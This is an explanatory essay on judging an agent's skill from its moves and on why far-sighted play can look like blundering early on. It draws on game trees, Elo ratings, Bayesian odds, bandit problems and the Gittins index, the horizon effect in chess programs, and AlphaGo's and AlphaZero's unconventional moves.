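# Inferring intelligence from observed behaviour, and why a capable player may look irrational early on

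## The question and the ideas it needs

Inferring intelligence from observed behaviour means judging how able an agent is by watching what it does. Teachers do this with pupils, biologists with animals, and chess players with their opponents. The agent can be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program, and the observer is whoever judges it. The observer sees the agent's actions and their results but not the reasoning behind them, and the same action can come from a great deal of reasoning or from none.

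Suppose that on move ten of a chess game, White puts a knight where Black can take it, and White would get only a pawn in return. Two spectators, Ruth and Omar, disagree about what this shows. Ruth decides that White is a beginner who overlooked the capture, while Omar decides that White is very strong and has seen something many moves ahead. They have watched the same ten moves, and neither can calculate far enough ahead to check who is right.

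Their disagreement raises two questions. Can a capable agent look weak early on because it plans further ahead than the observer can follow? And how much do an agent's moves reveal about its ability? The answers constrain each other. If cases like Omar's are common, Ruth's way of reading moves is unreliable. But if any apparent blunder can be read as part of a deep plan, we can't learn anything about ability by watching people play. That can't be right, since chess players judge each other's ability all the time and often do it well.

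### Capability, performance, intelligence and rationality

Calling White "clever" or "stupid" runs together several things that come apart in practice.

Capability is what an agent can do in a given kind of task when it tries. In a particular game, such as chess, "skill" means the same thing. Performance is what the agent does on one occasion. A grandmaster with a fever who leaves a rook undefended has performed badly but is as capable as ever. Performance can differ widely from capability. Berg calculates in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that, under one version of the standard model of chess ratings, a player rated 2,500 performs between 2,229 and 3,049 on about 95 per cent of occasions. The bottom of that range is ordinary master strength and the top is beyond any human's rating. The range follows from the curve the model assumes and was not measured, but it gives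 some idea of how little one game reveals about a player's skill.

Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many different kinds of task. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human, but its official version plays only standard chess and two variants with shuffled starting positions. It is very capable at chess but, in this sense, has hardly any intelligence. A gifted mathematician who learned the rules an hour ago is intelligent but may still play badly enough to lose to a child.

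Rationality is choosing the best available action given one's own goals and beliefs. It requires neither skill nor good results. A chess beginner who picks the best move given a false belief that knights cannot move backwards is rational but plays badly. A father who lets his daughter win because he wants her to enjoy the game is also rational, even though he plays badly.

Intelligence and rationality are the hardest of these to keep apart, and psychologists have argued for years about whether they are distinct. Stanovich and West (2014) argue in *What intelligence tests miss* that they are. In their best-known example, a puzzle by Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard said that the ball costs 10 pence. The right answer is 5 pence, and any of those students could have done the sum. Across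 a range of reasoning tasks, Stanovich and West put the correlation between performance and intelligence at roughly .20 to .35, so intelligence accounts for only about 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in any one task. In their university samples, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side was almost unrelated to intelligence.

Those figures probably overstate the separation, because scores on single tasks are noisy and noise lowers correlations. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people and found a correlation of .54, using a statistical method that isolates what several tests have in common. When Stanovich and his collaborators built a full test of rational thinking, Ritchie (2017) pointed out in a critical review that it correlated at .695 with a short set of verbal ability tests,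 which means the two share nearly half their variation. Bates, whose work appears in PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, would like the two research fields to merge. Given these correlations, the claim that intelligence tests miss rationality altogether looks wrong. But even the highest of them is consistent with many intelligent people reasoning badly on a given occasion, so an observer who sees someone do so should be slow to conclude that they are unintelligent.

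Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, measured the intelligence and rationality of 256 people and then had them play a game. They measured intelligence with a standard pattern-completion test. To measure rationality, they had each person make 25 choices about how to split points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with each equally likely. They scored how closely those choices fitted a single consistent set of preferences. This measure is narrower than the definition above, since someone can be perfectly consistent in pursuing a goal on false beliefs. The two scores correlated only mildly. The game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12. Each subject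 played only with partners from the same quarter of the rationality ranking.

By the later matches, the most consistent quarter of players cooperated nearly 80 per cent of the time and everyone else about 50 per cent. The difference came largely from what the paper calls action errors, in which a player means to cooperate but presses the wrong choice. In the second half of the session, the most consistent quarter made these errors at an estimated rate of 2.4 per cent, against 8.5 per cent for the rest. The paper argues that intelligence mainly affects transition errors, in which a player loses track of where she is in her own plan. That claim relies on an earlier experiment by Proto and colleagues. In the new data, the consistent group also made fewer transition errors (1.8 per cent against 3.8), so the effects of consistency and intelligence are less distinct than the paper suggests.

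For anyone judging players early, the most interesting result is that neither the rationality score nor the intelligence score predicted who would cooperate in the first round of the session. With only one yes-or-no choice per person, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Still, a large difference in how these people played emerged later, and their first moves gave no clear sign of it.

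### Game trees and the value of a position

Ruth and Omar disagree about what the knight move leads to. A game tree shows the possible continuations. Each branching point is a position, each branch is a legal move, and each tip is a finished game. A real chess position has far too many branches to draw, so suppose the tree starting from White's choice on move ten is very small. White scores 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

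| White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | Result for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the knight | trades queens | none needed | ½ |
| keeps the knight | attacks | none needed | 1 |
| offers the knight | declines it | none needed | 1 |
| offers the knight | takes it | gives check | 1 |
| offers the knight | takes it | retreats | 0 |

Backward induction solves a tree like this by starting at the end. The last choice is White's, after Black has taken the knight. Checking wins and retreating loses, so White checks, and the position after the capture is worth 1. One step earlier, Black decides whether to take the knight. White gets 1 either way, so offering the knight is worth 1. If White keeps the knight instead, Black can trade queens or attack. Black wants White's score to be low and so trades, which makes keeping the knight worth ½. Since 1 is more than ½, White offers the knight.

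The value of a position is the result it leads to if both sides play perfectly from there. At the top of this tree it is 1, a win for White. The cautious move is a real loss because it lowers the value by half a point. Ruth also counts the knight as lost, but that loss is only apparent because giving up the knight leaves the value at 1.

Ruth is not being foolish, though. Her horizon, the number of steps ahead that she takes into account, is two. She sees White offer the knight and Black take it, and then she counts the pieces. If a single entry in the table were changed so that the check led to a loss, backward induction would give 0 for offering the knight and ½ for keeping it. Ruth would then be right and White would have blundered, although everything inside her horizon would look the same as before.

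### What an engine's score means

A chess engine applies the same procedure to part of the tree. It searches possible continuations to some depth, estimates how good each resulting position is, and carries the estimates back up, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The search has to be partial because, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ, an engine that examined every move would get stuck at a depth of eight or perhaps ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish goes much deeper by discarding over 90 per cent of moves as unpromising, so it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a cruder search would have found.

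Engines traditionally report their estimates in hundredths of a pawn, because the score once tracked who had more pieces. Stockfish's score now only loosely reflects the piece count. A score of +1.00 means that the side ahead would win half its games from that position against an equally strong engine, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw.

This makes the score different in kind from the value of the position. With perfect play, a chess position is won, drawn or lost. Scores in between describe how often a strong but fallible player would convert the advantage. The scale also changes between versions. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a Stockfish update of 1 September 2026 changed only the displayed scores, so that an old score of 78 hundredths of a pawn now appears as roughly 100. An observer who gives the size of a mistake in pawns therefore has to name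 the engine and version.

### What an Elo rating means

Engine scores grade positions. Elo ratings grade players, and they do it purely from results. The system turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. If D is player A's rating minus player B's, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a player rated 2,500 faces one rated 2,300, D is 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same figure. The 400 is a scaling choice. According to the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), American players already treated 200 points as the width of a class, and Arpad Elo scaled his formula so that a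 one-class difference gave an expected score of about 75 per cent.

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is not the same as the probability of winning. Seventy-six points from a hundred games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Draws are common among strong players, and Berg found that 35 to 55 per cent of games between equally rated players were drawn. Ratings are meaningful only relative to one another, although the chess world keeps them fairly stable. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, give the usual landmarks of 2,200 for a master, 2,500 for a grandmaster and around 2,800 for a world champion.

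After a game, the federation changes a player's rating by a fixed factor times the gap between the actual and the expected score. For players who have reached 2,400 the factor is 10, so a player rated 2,500 who loses to one rated 2,300 drops 7.6 points. A single result changes a rating little, which is sensible given how much performance varies. The calculation doesn't include the quality of the moves. If White wins, White gains the same number of points whether the knight offer was a brilliant sacrifice or a blunder that Black failed to punish. This is one reason Regan and Haworth set out to rate players by their moves instead.

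### Weighing a single move

Ruth and Omar have only the moves to go on. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind on such evidence, and in its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the two hypotheses are that White is a master and that White is a novice. Ruth knows that mostly novices play at this club, so she starts with odds of 1 to 4 that White is a master. Omar has heard that White gives lessons, so he starts with odds of 4 to 1. They agree that a master gives up a knight for a pawn this early in 2 games out of 100, and a novice in 8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2/8, or one quarter. Ruth's odds fall to 1 to 16, about a 6 per cent chance that White is a master, and Omar's fall to even.

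The move should make both of them think less of White. Their final estimates differ widely because their initial estimates did, and if Omar is more impressed than before, he has misjudged the evidence by his own figures. He would need a likelihood ratio above 1 to justify thinking more of White. Suppose he can see that this sacrifice wins by force, and judges that a master would find it in 30 games out of 100 and a novice would stumble into it in 3. Then the ratio is 10 and his odds rise to 40 to 1. How much an observer can learn about a player from a move therefore depends on how well the observer understands the move.

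The starting odds are easy to forget. Stanovich and West describe a virus that infects one person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Asked how likely someone with a positive result is to be infected, people most often say 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, because the starting odds of 1 to 999 are multiplied by a likelihood ratio of only 20. Similarly, in a room full of novices, a player who makes one brilliant move may still be more likely to be a novice than an expert.

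When the likelihood ratio is 1, an observation favours neither hypothesis, and repeating it doesn't help. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues ran into this problem when inferring which rule each subject was following. A defection might be a slip or a deliberate punishment, so they added up the probabilities of every hidden sequence of intentions and errors that could have produced the choices they saw. Two candidate rules still tied repeatedly. Tit for tat copies the partner's last move, while grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. As long as nobody defects, the two rules produce identical play. Even a second model that used each subject's whole session clearly separated only 12.5 per cent of the ties.

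## Why good long-term play can look bad at first

When White offered the knight, Ruth saw White lose about two pawns' worth of material, since a knight is worth roughly three pawns and White got one back. But in the small tree, White had lost nothing. How much these two assessments can differ depends on what each measures.

### Real loss and apparent loss

A move's real loss is the value of the position before the move minus the value after it. The best move preserves the value, so its real loss is zero, and no move's real loss can be negative. In chess, a real loss can only be 0, ½ or 1, because the only results are a win, a draw and a defeat.

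Real losses add up exactly. White's moves can lower the value for White but never raise it, and Black's moves can raise it but never lower it. At the end of the game, therefore,

White's result = starting value − White's real losses + Black's real losses

A perfect player is one whose real losses are all zero. Such a player always gets at least the starting value, and does better only when the opponent makes a mistake.

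Apparent loss depends on the observer's measure, such as pieces or points, and her horizon, which is how far ahead she looks. For each available move, she works out how well the player would stand by that measure at that horizon, assuming sensible play until then. The apparent loss is the highest of these figures minus the figure for the move the player made. If she looks ahead to the end of the game and counts results instead of pieces, the apparent loss equals the real loss.

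Over any finite horizon, a perfect long-term player can score lower, by any amount, than a player who maximises points within that horizon. For example, a game might start by letting the player either take nothing or give up a million points and get a million and one back at step fifty-one. A perfect player gives up the points because doing so gains one point overall. An observer who looks only fifty steps ahead sees just the million-point loss. Looking further ahead would reveal the gain in this game, but not in one with a long enough delay.

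*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes a position in which a former world champion, playing twenty games at once, gave up his queen for no immediate gain. Just after Black took the queen, he seemed to have lost the equivalent of about nine pawns. In fact he had lost nothing, because the sacrifice led to a forced checkmate nine moves later, 19 half-moves from the start of the combination. The best programs of 1974 looked about five half-moves ahead and could not find the move. Berliner thought that nearly every master would find it, because Black has few choices along the way. The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard the plan is to see.

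### An investment game

Tom and Nina each play a ten-round game alone, starting with a capital of 1. In every round, a player either doubles the capital or scores it. Scoring adds the capital to the player's points and leaves the capital unchanged. Only points count at the end. Tom scores every round, while Nina doubles eight times and then scores twice.

| After round | Tom's points | Tom's capital | Nina's points | Nina's capital |
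|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 256 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 512 | 256 |

With two rounds to go, Tom leads 8 to 0. He loses 512 to 10.

Backward induction shows that nobody can beat Nina's total. With one round left, the best move is to score, so each unit of capital is worth 1 point. With two rounds left, scoring twice and doubling before scoring both yield 2 points per unit. With three or more left, doubling is strictly better, and every extra round doubles what a unit of capital is worth. At the start, with ten rounds to go, the single unit is therefore worth 2⁹, or 512. (Doubling nine times and scoring once reaches the same total.)

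Tom's first move scored 1 point and put him in the lead, but he could then add at most 256 more. This lowered his highest possible total from 512 to 257, a loss of 255 points. His next seven moves lowered it by another 127, 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The losses add up to 502, the difference between his result and Nina's, and just over half of that came from the first move.

An observer who judges each round only by the points scored in it would think Nina is the one making mistakes. Her play looks worse to this observer as her plan progresses, because the points she forgoes double each round, from 1 in the first to 128 in the eighth. After eight rounds, she appears to have lost 255 points and has scored none.

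An observer who looks at capital sees Nina ahead from the start, by 2 to 1 after one round and 256 to 1 after eight. But capital alone can also mislead, since a player who doubles in all ten rounds finishes with a capital of 1,024 and no points. The correct measure adds the points already scored to the points the capital can still earn. After round eight, each unit of capital can still earn 2 points, so Nina's total is 512 and Tom's is 10, which are also their final scores.

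An observer who counts points can also approve of Nina's first move, without knowing how her ten-round plan ends, by looking three rounds ahead. Over those rounds, doubling twice and then scoring earns 4 points, while any plan that starts by scoring earns at most 3. Only an observer who looks very few rounds ahead, or who judges only by the points scored so far, would mistake her first move for a bad one.

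### Paying to find out

Nina's critics only have to wait two more rounds to see that they were wrong. Exploration is harder for an observer to judge, because a good exploratory move often never leads to a gain.

Suppose a safe option pays 0.5 a round. Nobody has tried a second option, which pays 1 every round with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays 0 every round. A single try settles which it is. With n rounds left, including the present one, the safe option earns 0.5n. Trying the new option earns n if it is good. If it is bad, the player gets nothing this round and goes back to the safe option for the other n − 1. The average is

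0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4

This is more than 0.5n whenever n is greater than 4. With ten rounds left, trying the new option yields 5.6 on average, while leaving it alone yields 5. When chance affects the outcome, the value of a position means the average result of the best plan given what the player knows, so a move with no real loss can still turn out badly.

In this example, good play usually looks bad at first. Four times in five, the observer sees the player give up half a point, get nothing and return to the safe option, with no later success to justify the move. Three such untried options make the start look even worse. With ten rounds left, the best plan is to try them one after another until one succeeds, and the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. So more than half the time, a perfect player scores nothing in the first three rounds, while someone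 who never experiments scores 1.5 points.

The arithmetic also explains why these losses come early. With ten rounds left, playing safe once and exploring in the next round is worth 5.5, which is 0.1 less than exploring at once. With four or fewer rounds left, exploring gains nothing. A player who goes back to an option that has already paid 0 is making a mistake, so an observer who knows the rules can tell an explorer from a poor player fairly soon.

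Statisticians call choices like this bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) traces work on the problem back to 1933 and gives a drug trial as the standard illustration. Doctors want to learn which treatment is best and also to treat the patients in the trial well. Giving each treatment to some patients helps the doctors learn, but it means that some patients receive a worse treatment.

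The problem had a reputation for being practically unsolvable until Gittins and Jones solved a large class of cases in 1974. Their solution gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, explains the index by comparing an uncertain option with a machine that pays a known amount every round. The option's index is the known amount at which the player would be indifferent about which of the two to play first, if free to switch later. By the theorem, always playing the option with the highest index maximises the expected total reward if the options are independent, an option stays as it is while nobody plays it, and future rewards count for less at a steady rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

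The index of an untested option can be far above its expected success rate. Suppose a new drug's cure rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every rate equally likely, so that its expected cure rate is 50 per cent. Weber's table gives its index as 0.7029 for a discount factor of 0.9. For a decision-maker who gives more weight to future results, with a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues give 0.8699. At that higher discount factor, a doctor should try the new drug on the next patient even if an existing drug reliably cures 86 per cent. An observer who compares cure rates will see the doctor choose a drug expected to cure 50 per cent of patients over one that cures 86 per cent.

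More evidence about an option can even count against it. Suppose one drug has worked once and failed twice, while another has worked five times and failed six. For someone who began with no opinion, the estimated chances of a cure next time are 0.40 and 0.46. The indices at a discount factor of 0.9 are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the first drug is the right choice by a whisker, although it has the worse record. (Weber's slides print the chances as 0.43 and 0.47, which seems to come from counting the trials differently from his index table. The order is the same.)

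A very patient player cares about how good an option might turn out to be. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) proves a precise version of this for payoffs that follow a bell curve. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option's Gittins index is roughly the level that the player thinks its true average has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. The approximation becomes exact as patience grows without limit. A player who ranks options by how good they could plausibly be will often seem wildly optimistic to someone who ranks them by their averages.

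An observer who allows for the value of information only one step ahead can still mistake good play for bad. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives a small example. A player has a prize of 10 in hand and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, keeping only the best prize at the end. Box A contains 14 with probability ½, Box B contains 18 with probability ⅕, and each is otherwise empty. If the player could open only one box, A would be better, averaging 11 after fees against 10.6 for B. But the player can open the second box if the first is empty, which makes B the better box to open first, averaging 11.4 against 11.3 for starting with A.

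Opening B first is better because a player who opens A first and finds 14 should stop there, and so never finds the 18 that B may hold. A one-in-five chance of 4 more isn't worth a fee of 1. An observer who looks only one step ahead thinks that opening B first loses 0.4, but it loses nothing, and the move she prefers loses 0.1. Box B is empty four times in five, which makes her criticism seem justified. The stakes here are tiny, but Scully and Terenin cite a construction by Singla in which the gap between looking one step ahead and playing perfectly has no limit.

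It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to a game like chess. The index theorem requires that choosing one option leave the others unchanged, but a chess move changes the prospects of every later move. Both players can also see the whole position, so within a single game there is little to explore apart from the opponent. Exploration is therefore a poor explanation of why White gave up a knight on move ten, though it is a good explanation of early losses in unfamiliar tasks, such as a new job or a game with a hidden map.

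### Moves that all win

Some moves look odd because the player cares only about the result, not because they are part of a plan. Suppose White has a king, a queen and a rook against a lone king, and carelessly lets Black take the rook. White appears to lose the five pawns that a rook is worth, but the real loss is zero because the queen and king can still force checkmate. Most human players would keep the rook in case they made a mistake later, but a perfect player who cares only about the result has no reason to prefer keeping it. Some strong Go programs give away points for much the same reason, as they aim to win by any margin.

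A perfect player could look weak from the first move if it were indifferent between moves that lead to the same result. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a great many opening moves keep the draw, probably including small advances of the pawns at the edge of the board. A perfect player that chose among the drawing moves at random would never lose, but it would drift into cramped, passive positions that a grandmaster would hate to defend, and it would put little pressure on its opponents. Since it could win only when the other side made a mistake, it might draw nearly every game against a top engine. Its expected score would then be close to ½, so its Elo rating would be close to the engine's.

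Even among players who never make a real error, some would win far more games than others, because they choose the drawing moves that are hardest for an opponent to answer.

### The horizon effect

In the examples so far, the observer has been short-sighted. A short-sighted player's moves can look just as strange, but they cause real losses.

Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Chess programs of the time searched to a fixed depth, played out any pending captures, and then scored the position. Anything they could not detect at that point had no influence on their choice of move. Berliner described two forms of the resulting errors.

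In the first, a program gives up material to postpone an unavoidable loss. One of Berliner's positions has a doomed white bishop. If the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances and traps it, and a search of three half-moves detects this. But suppose White first pushes a pawn to attack a black knight, and Black takes the pawn. The bishop's retreat is now the last of the three half-moves. The pawn advance that traps the bishop isn't a capture, so the final check ignores it. The program therefore gives up the pawn, having scored the bishop as safe and the pawn as the only loss. On the next move the threat is still there, and the program gives up more material, this time a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs continue like this for five or six moves, until they had turned a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

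*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of an article Friedel published in 1983, shows a chess position in which Black wins easily by letting a doomed rook go. Many programs of the period instead sacrificed four pawns, one after another, to block the attacking bishop. This turned a win into a draw, a loss of half a point. Friedel adds that a modern engine wins this position even with a thousandth of a second per move.

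The second form is Tom's mistake in the investment game. A program takes a gain because it falls within its horizon, although waiting would bring a larger one. In one of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would guarantee that it becomes a queen. A program that searches three half-moves ahead misses this and pushes the pawn at once, which lets Black give up a knight to remove it. White still comes out ahead, but now has to force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Berliner compares the pawn to money in the bank, which the program should not have spent before considering other ways to spend it.

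Searching deeper helps less than one might expect, because there may still be something important just beyond the point where the search stops. Some programs checked their intended line by extending it two more half-moves. According to Berliner, that catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two.

A spectator who sees no further ahead than the program is in the same position as Ruth. They can't tell the difference between White's sacrifice of a pawn to delay losing a bishop and the champion's sacrifice of a queen to force checkmate.

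### Moves aimed at one opponent

Friedel also exploited the horizon effect. In another of his positions, Black has some dangerous pawns and a knight stuck in the corner next to White's king. White can take the knight, but then the black king advances and the pawns win. Every other move also loses against a good opponent. Friedel, playing White against a 1983 chess computer at a low setting, moved his king away from the knight.

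This looks absurd because the knight was free. But with White's king one step away, the computer found that its natural winning move would lose the knight, and that sacrificing a pawn would delay the capture beyond its search horizon. The computer gave up one pawn and then another, and White drew. Friedel's king move had a real loss of zero, because White was lost whatever he did, and it helped only because of how this particular opponent would respond.

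Other moves of this kind really do worsen the position. Suppose White can choose between a sound move that leads to a certain draw and a trap that loses to one good reply but wins against anything else. Against best play, the trap lowers the value of the position from ½ to 0. But if White judges that this opponent will find the good reply only one time in five, the trap scores 0.8 on average and the sound move scores 0.5. Setting the trap is rational as long as White believes the opponent's chance of finding the reply is below one half.

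This is a problem for any observer who grades players by their real losses. Even an observer who knew the true value of every position would grade the trap as a serious blunder, even though it was the best move available against this opponent. To grade it fairly, she would also need to know what White had reason to believe about Black.

### From a long horizon to odd early play

Omar argued that White was very strong because White had seen further than anyone watching. People often argue similarly that capable agents plan far ahead, so their early moves will look irrational to the rest of us. This argument needs four premises.

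1. The agent plans further ahead than the observer looks.
2. In the best plan, the costs come before the returns.
3. The observer's measure picks up the costs and misses what they buy.
4. No plan that is at least as good also looks good along the way.

If all four premises hold and the agent follows a best plan, its early moves will look like mistakes. The first premise, which people usually stress, contributes very little to this conclusion.

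For example, the investment game could have a different rule, where investing adds 0.1 to the capital instead of doubling it. Investing in the first round then gives up 1 point and adds at most 0.1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, so it loses points overall. The best total is now 10, and Tom has the right strategy. A perfect player who sees all ten rounds ahead makes the same moves as someone who sees only one, so the second premise fails and the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its long horizon.

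The third premise fails for anyone who watches Nina's capital. Experienced chess players are in a similar position. Besides counting pieces, they look at how exposed the king is and how freely the pieces can move, where the benefits of a sacrifice usually appear first. An expert can often see that White has gained an advantage in exchange for the knight without being able to calculate the win, while a beginner who only counts pieces sees just the lost knight. How irrational a strong player looks therefore depends heavily on who is watching, which claims that an agent's moves will look irrational "to us" tend to leave out.

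People most often overlook the fourth premise. Suppose the original game had a third option, which doubles the capital and also scores 1 point. The best possible total would then be 9 + 512 = 521, reached by using this option nine times and then scoring the capital. This plan is as far-sighted as Nina's and its returns are just as delayed, but an observer who reads only the scoreboard would see the player level with Tom after each of the first nine rounds and never behind.

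How often such a plan exists depends on the task. In chess it probably exists most of the time, because extra pieces help with almost anything a player might want to do later, which is also why counting pieces works as a rough measure. A far-sighted player will usually take a free rook, as a beginner would. Sometimes no plan that gives up less material works as well as a sacrifice, but the argument gives no reason to expect this in a typical opening. The argument is stronger where early losses are unavoidable and what they gain is hard to see, as when a company spends years on research before it has anything to sell, or when a player has to try unfamiliar options to learn about them.

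Even where all four premises hold and a capable agent would look bad early on, an agent who looks bad early on may not be capable. A third player in the original game might double every round because he has forgotten that only points count. He would make the same moves as Nina through round eight, and would match the other best plan, which doubles nine times and scores once, through round nine. He would then double again in the last round and finish with no points.

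## Chess and Go moves that experts took for mistakes

Omar's reading of the knight move would be more plausible if very strong players often made early moves that experts mistook for errors. The best-documented cases are moves by computer programs.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought that such a move gave the opponent too much, who could reply by taking secure territory along the fourth line.

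Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play AlphaGo's move 37. According to the Korean newspaper 경향신문, in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*, the first verdict was that AlphaGo had made a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and lost after 211 moves. Later analysis by the newer program KataGo supports the move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

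Contrary to the Korean account, move 37 can't strictly speaking have decided the game, because even the best move only preserves the value of a position. Either AlphaGo was already winning or Lee made a mistake somewhere. Move 37 may well have made a mistake more likely.

DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This figure describes how human players would choose in that position, not how often AlphaGo makes such moves. It came from the part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in strong players' games. Moves that people almost never play are rare in such data, so the exact figure is less reliable than the conclusion that a human was very unlikely to play the move.

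### Corner invasions and half-point wins

The early 3-3 invasion can come much sooner, within the first ten moves. One player has a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. The other plays underneath it, on the 3-3 point, and takes a small territory in the corner. In return, the first player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers taught that invading this early was a mistake because the wall was worth more than the corner.

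Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. In some of them it invaded the corner early at the 3-3 point, but left out an exchange that players had treated as the natural end of the sequence. That exchange strengthened the opponent's wall, so part of the old objection to the early invasion was really an objection to the usual follow-up. Professionals soon copied the invasion. In April 2026 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, played an exhibition game against Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked professional. Hassabis invaded at the 3-3 point, which *'알파고 아버지' 허사비스* (김, 2026) describes as a typical AI move. Shin's move 18 resembled AlphaGo's move 37.

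AlphaGo also puzzled spectators by giving away points when it was ahead, because it was trained to win regardless of the margin. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first of three games. Someone counting territory would have taken these moves for small errors. But they come late, once a program is ahead, so they can't explain why a strong player would look weak at the start.

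### AlphaZero's sacrifices and older gambits

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports 1,000 games against Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In its most admired wins, AlphaZero made long-term sacrifices, giving up a pawn or more with no forced way to regain the material. In return, its opponent's pieces had few useful moves for the next thirty turns.

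These games are weaker support for Omar than they seem. In one famous win from an earlier match, AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the first eight moves of the Queen's Indian opening, but grandmasters were already playing that sacrifice. Most human commentators admired AlphaZero's style at once, while Stockfish misjudged the sacrifices. At that time, Stockfish scored positions using hand-written rules that put a lot of weight on material. Beating Stockfish also doesn't prove that a sacrifice was sound, since an unsound move can still win if the opponent then makes a mistake.

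Players have offered pawns in the opening for centuries, and engines can now check those gambits. In the King's Gambit, White offers a pawn on move two. Bobby Fischer, later world champion, claimed in a 1961 article that it loses by force. Recent versions of Stockfish typically put White between half a pawn and a pawn behind, depending on the version and how long it searches. On Stockfish's current scale, a side that is one pawn ahead wins half its games against an equal engine, so Fischer was probably right that the gambit is inferior and wrong that it loses by force.

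In 1918 Frank Marshall played what is now called the Marshall Attack against José Raúl Capablanca, offering a pawn on Black's eighth move. Capablanca took it, survived the attack and won. Engines now score the main lines as close to equal (0.00), and elite players choose the opening as a reliable way to draw with Black. The Queen's Gambit hardly counts as a sacrifice, because White can usually regain the pawn.

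### Moves that are provably perfect

A chess engine's evaluation of a move is a good estimate, but an endgame tablebase gives a proven result. It lists the value of every position with few enough pieces left, calculated by working backward from the checkmates. Complete tables now exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early endgame table to defend with king and rook against king and queen. His opponent was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion. Textbooks called the ending an easy win for the queen and advised the defender to keep the rook near the king. Thompson's program sometimes moved the rook away when this looked suicidal, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

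Longer wins look even stranger. In one position with king, rook and knight against king and two knights, the stronger side needs 262 moves to force checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the solution and thought a grandmaster would understand it no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. For most of the solution, the pieces move around without visible progress.

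So perfect play can be unintelligible to the best human players. But the 262-move win would be a draw under tournament rules, because it goes far more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Tablebases also cover only positions with few pieces left, so we can't use them to see what perfect play looks like early in the game, when the usual guides, such as development and king safety, matter more.

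### What human players learned

If experts learn to find such moves themselves, the moves were unfamiliar but not beyond human understanding. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. Human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were good more often than earlier new moves had been.

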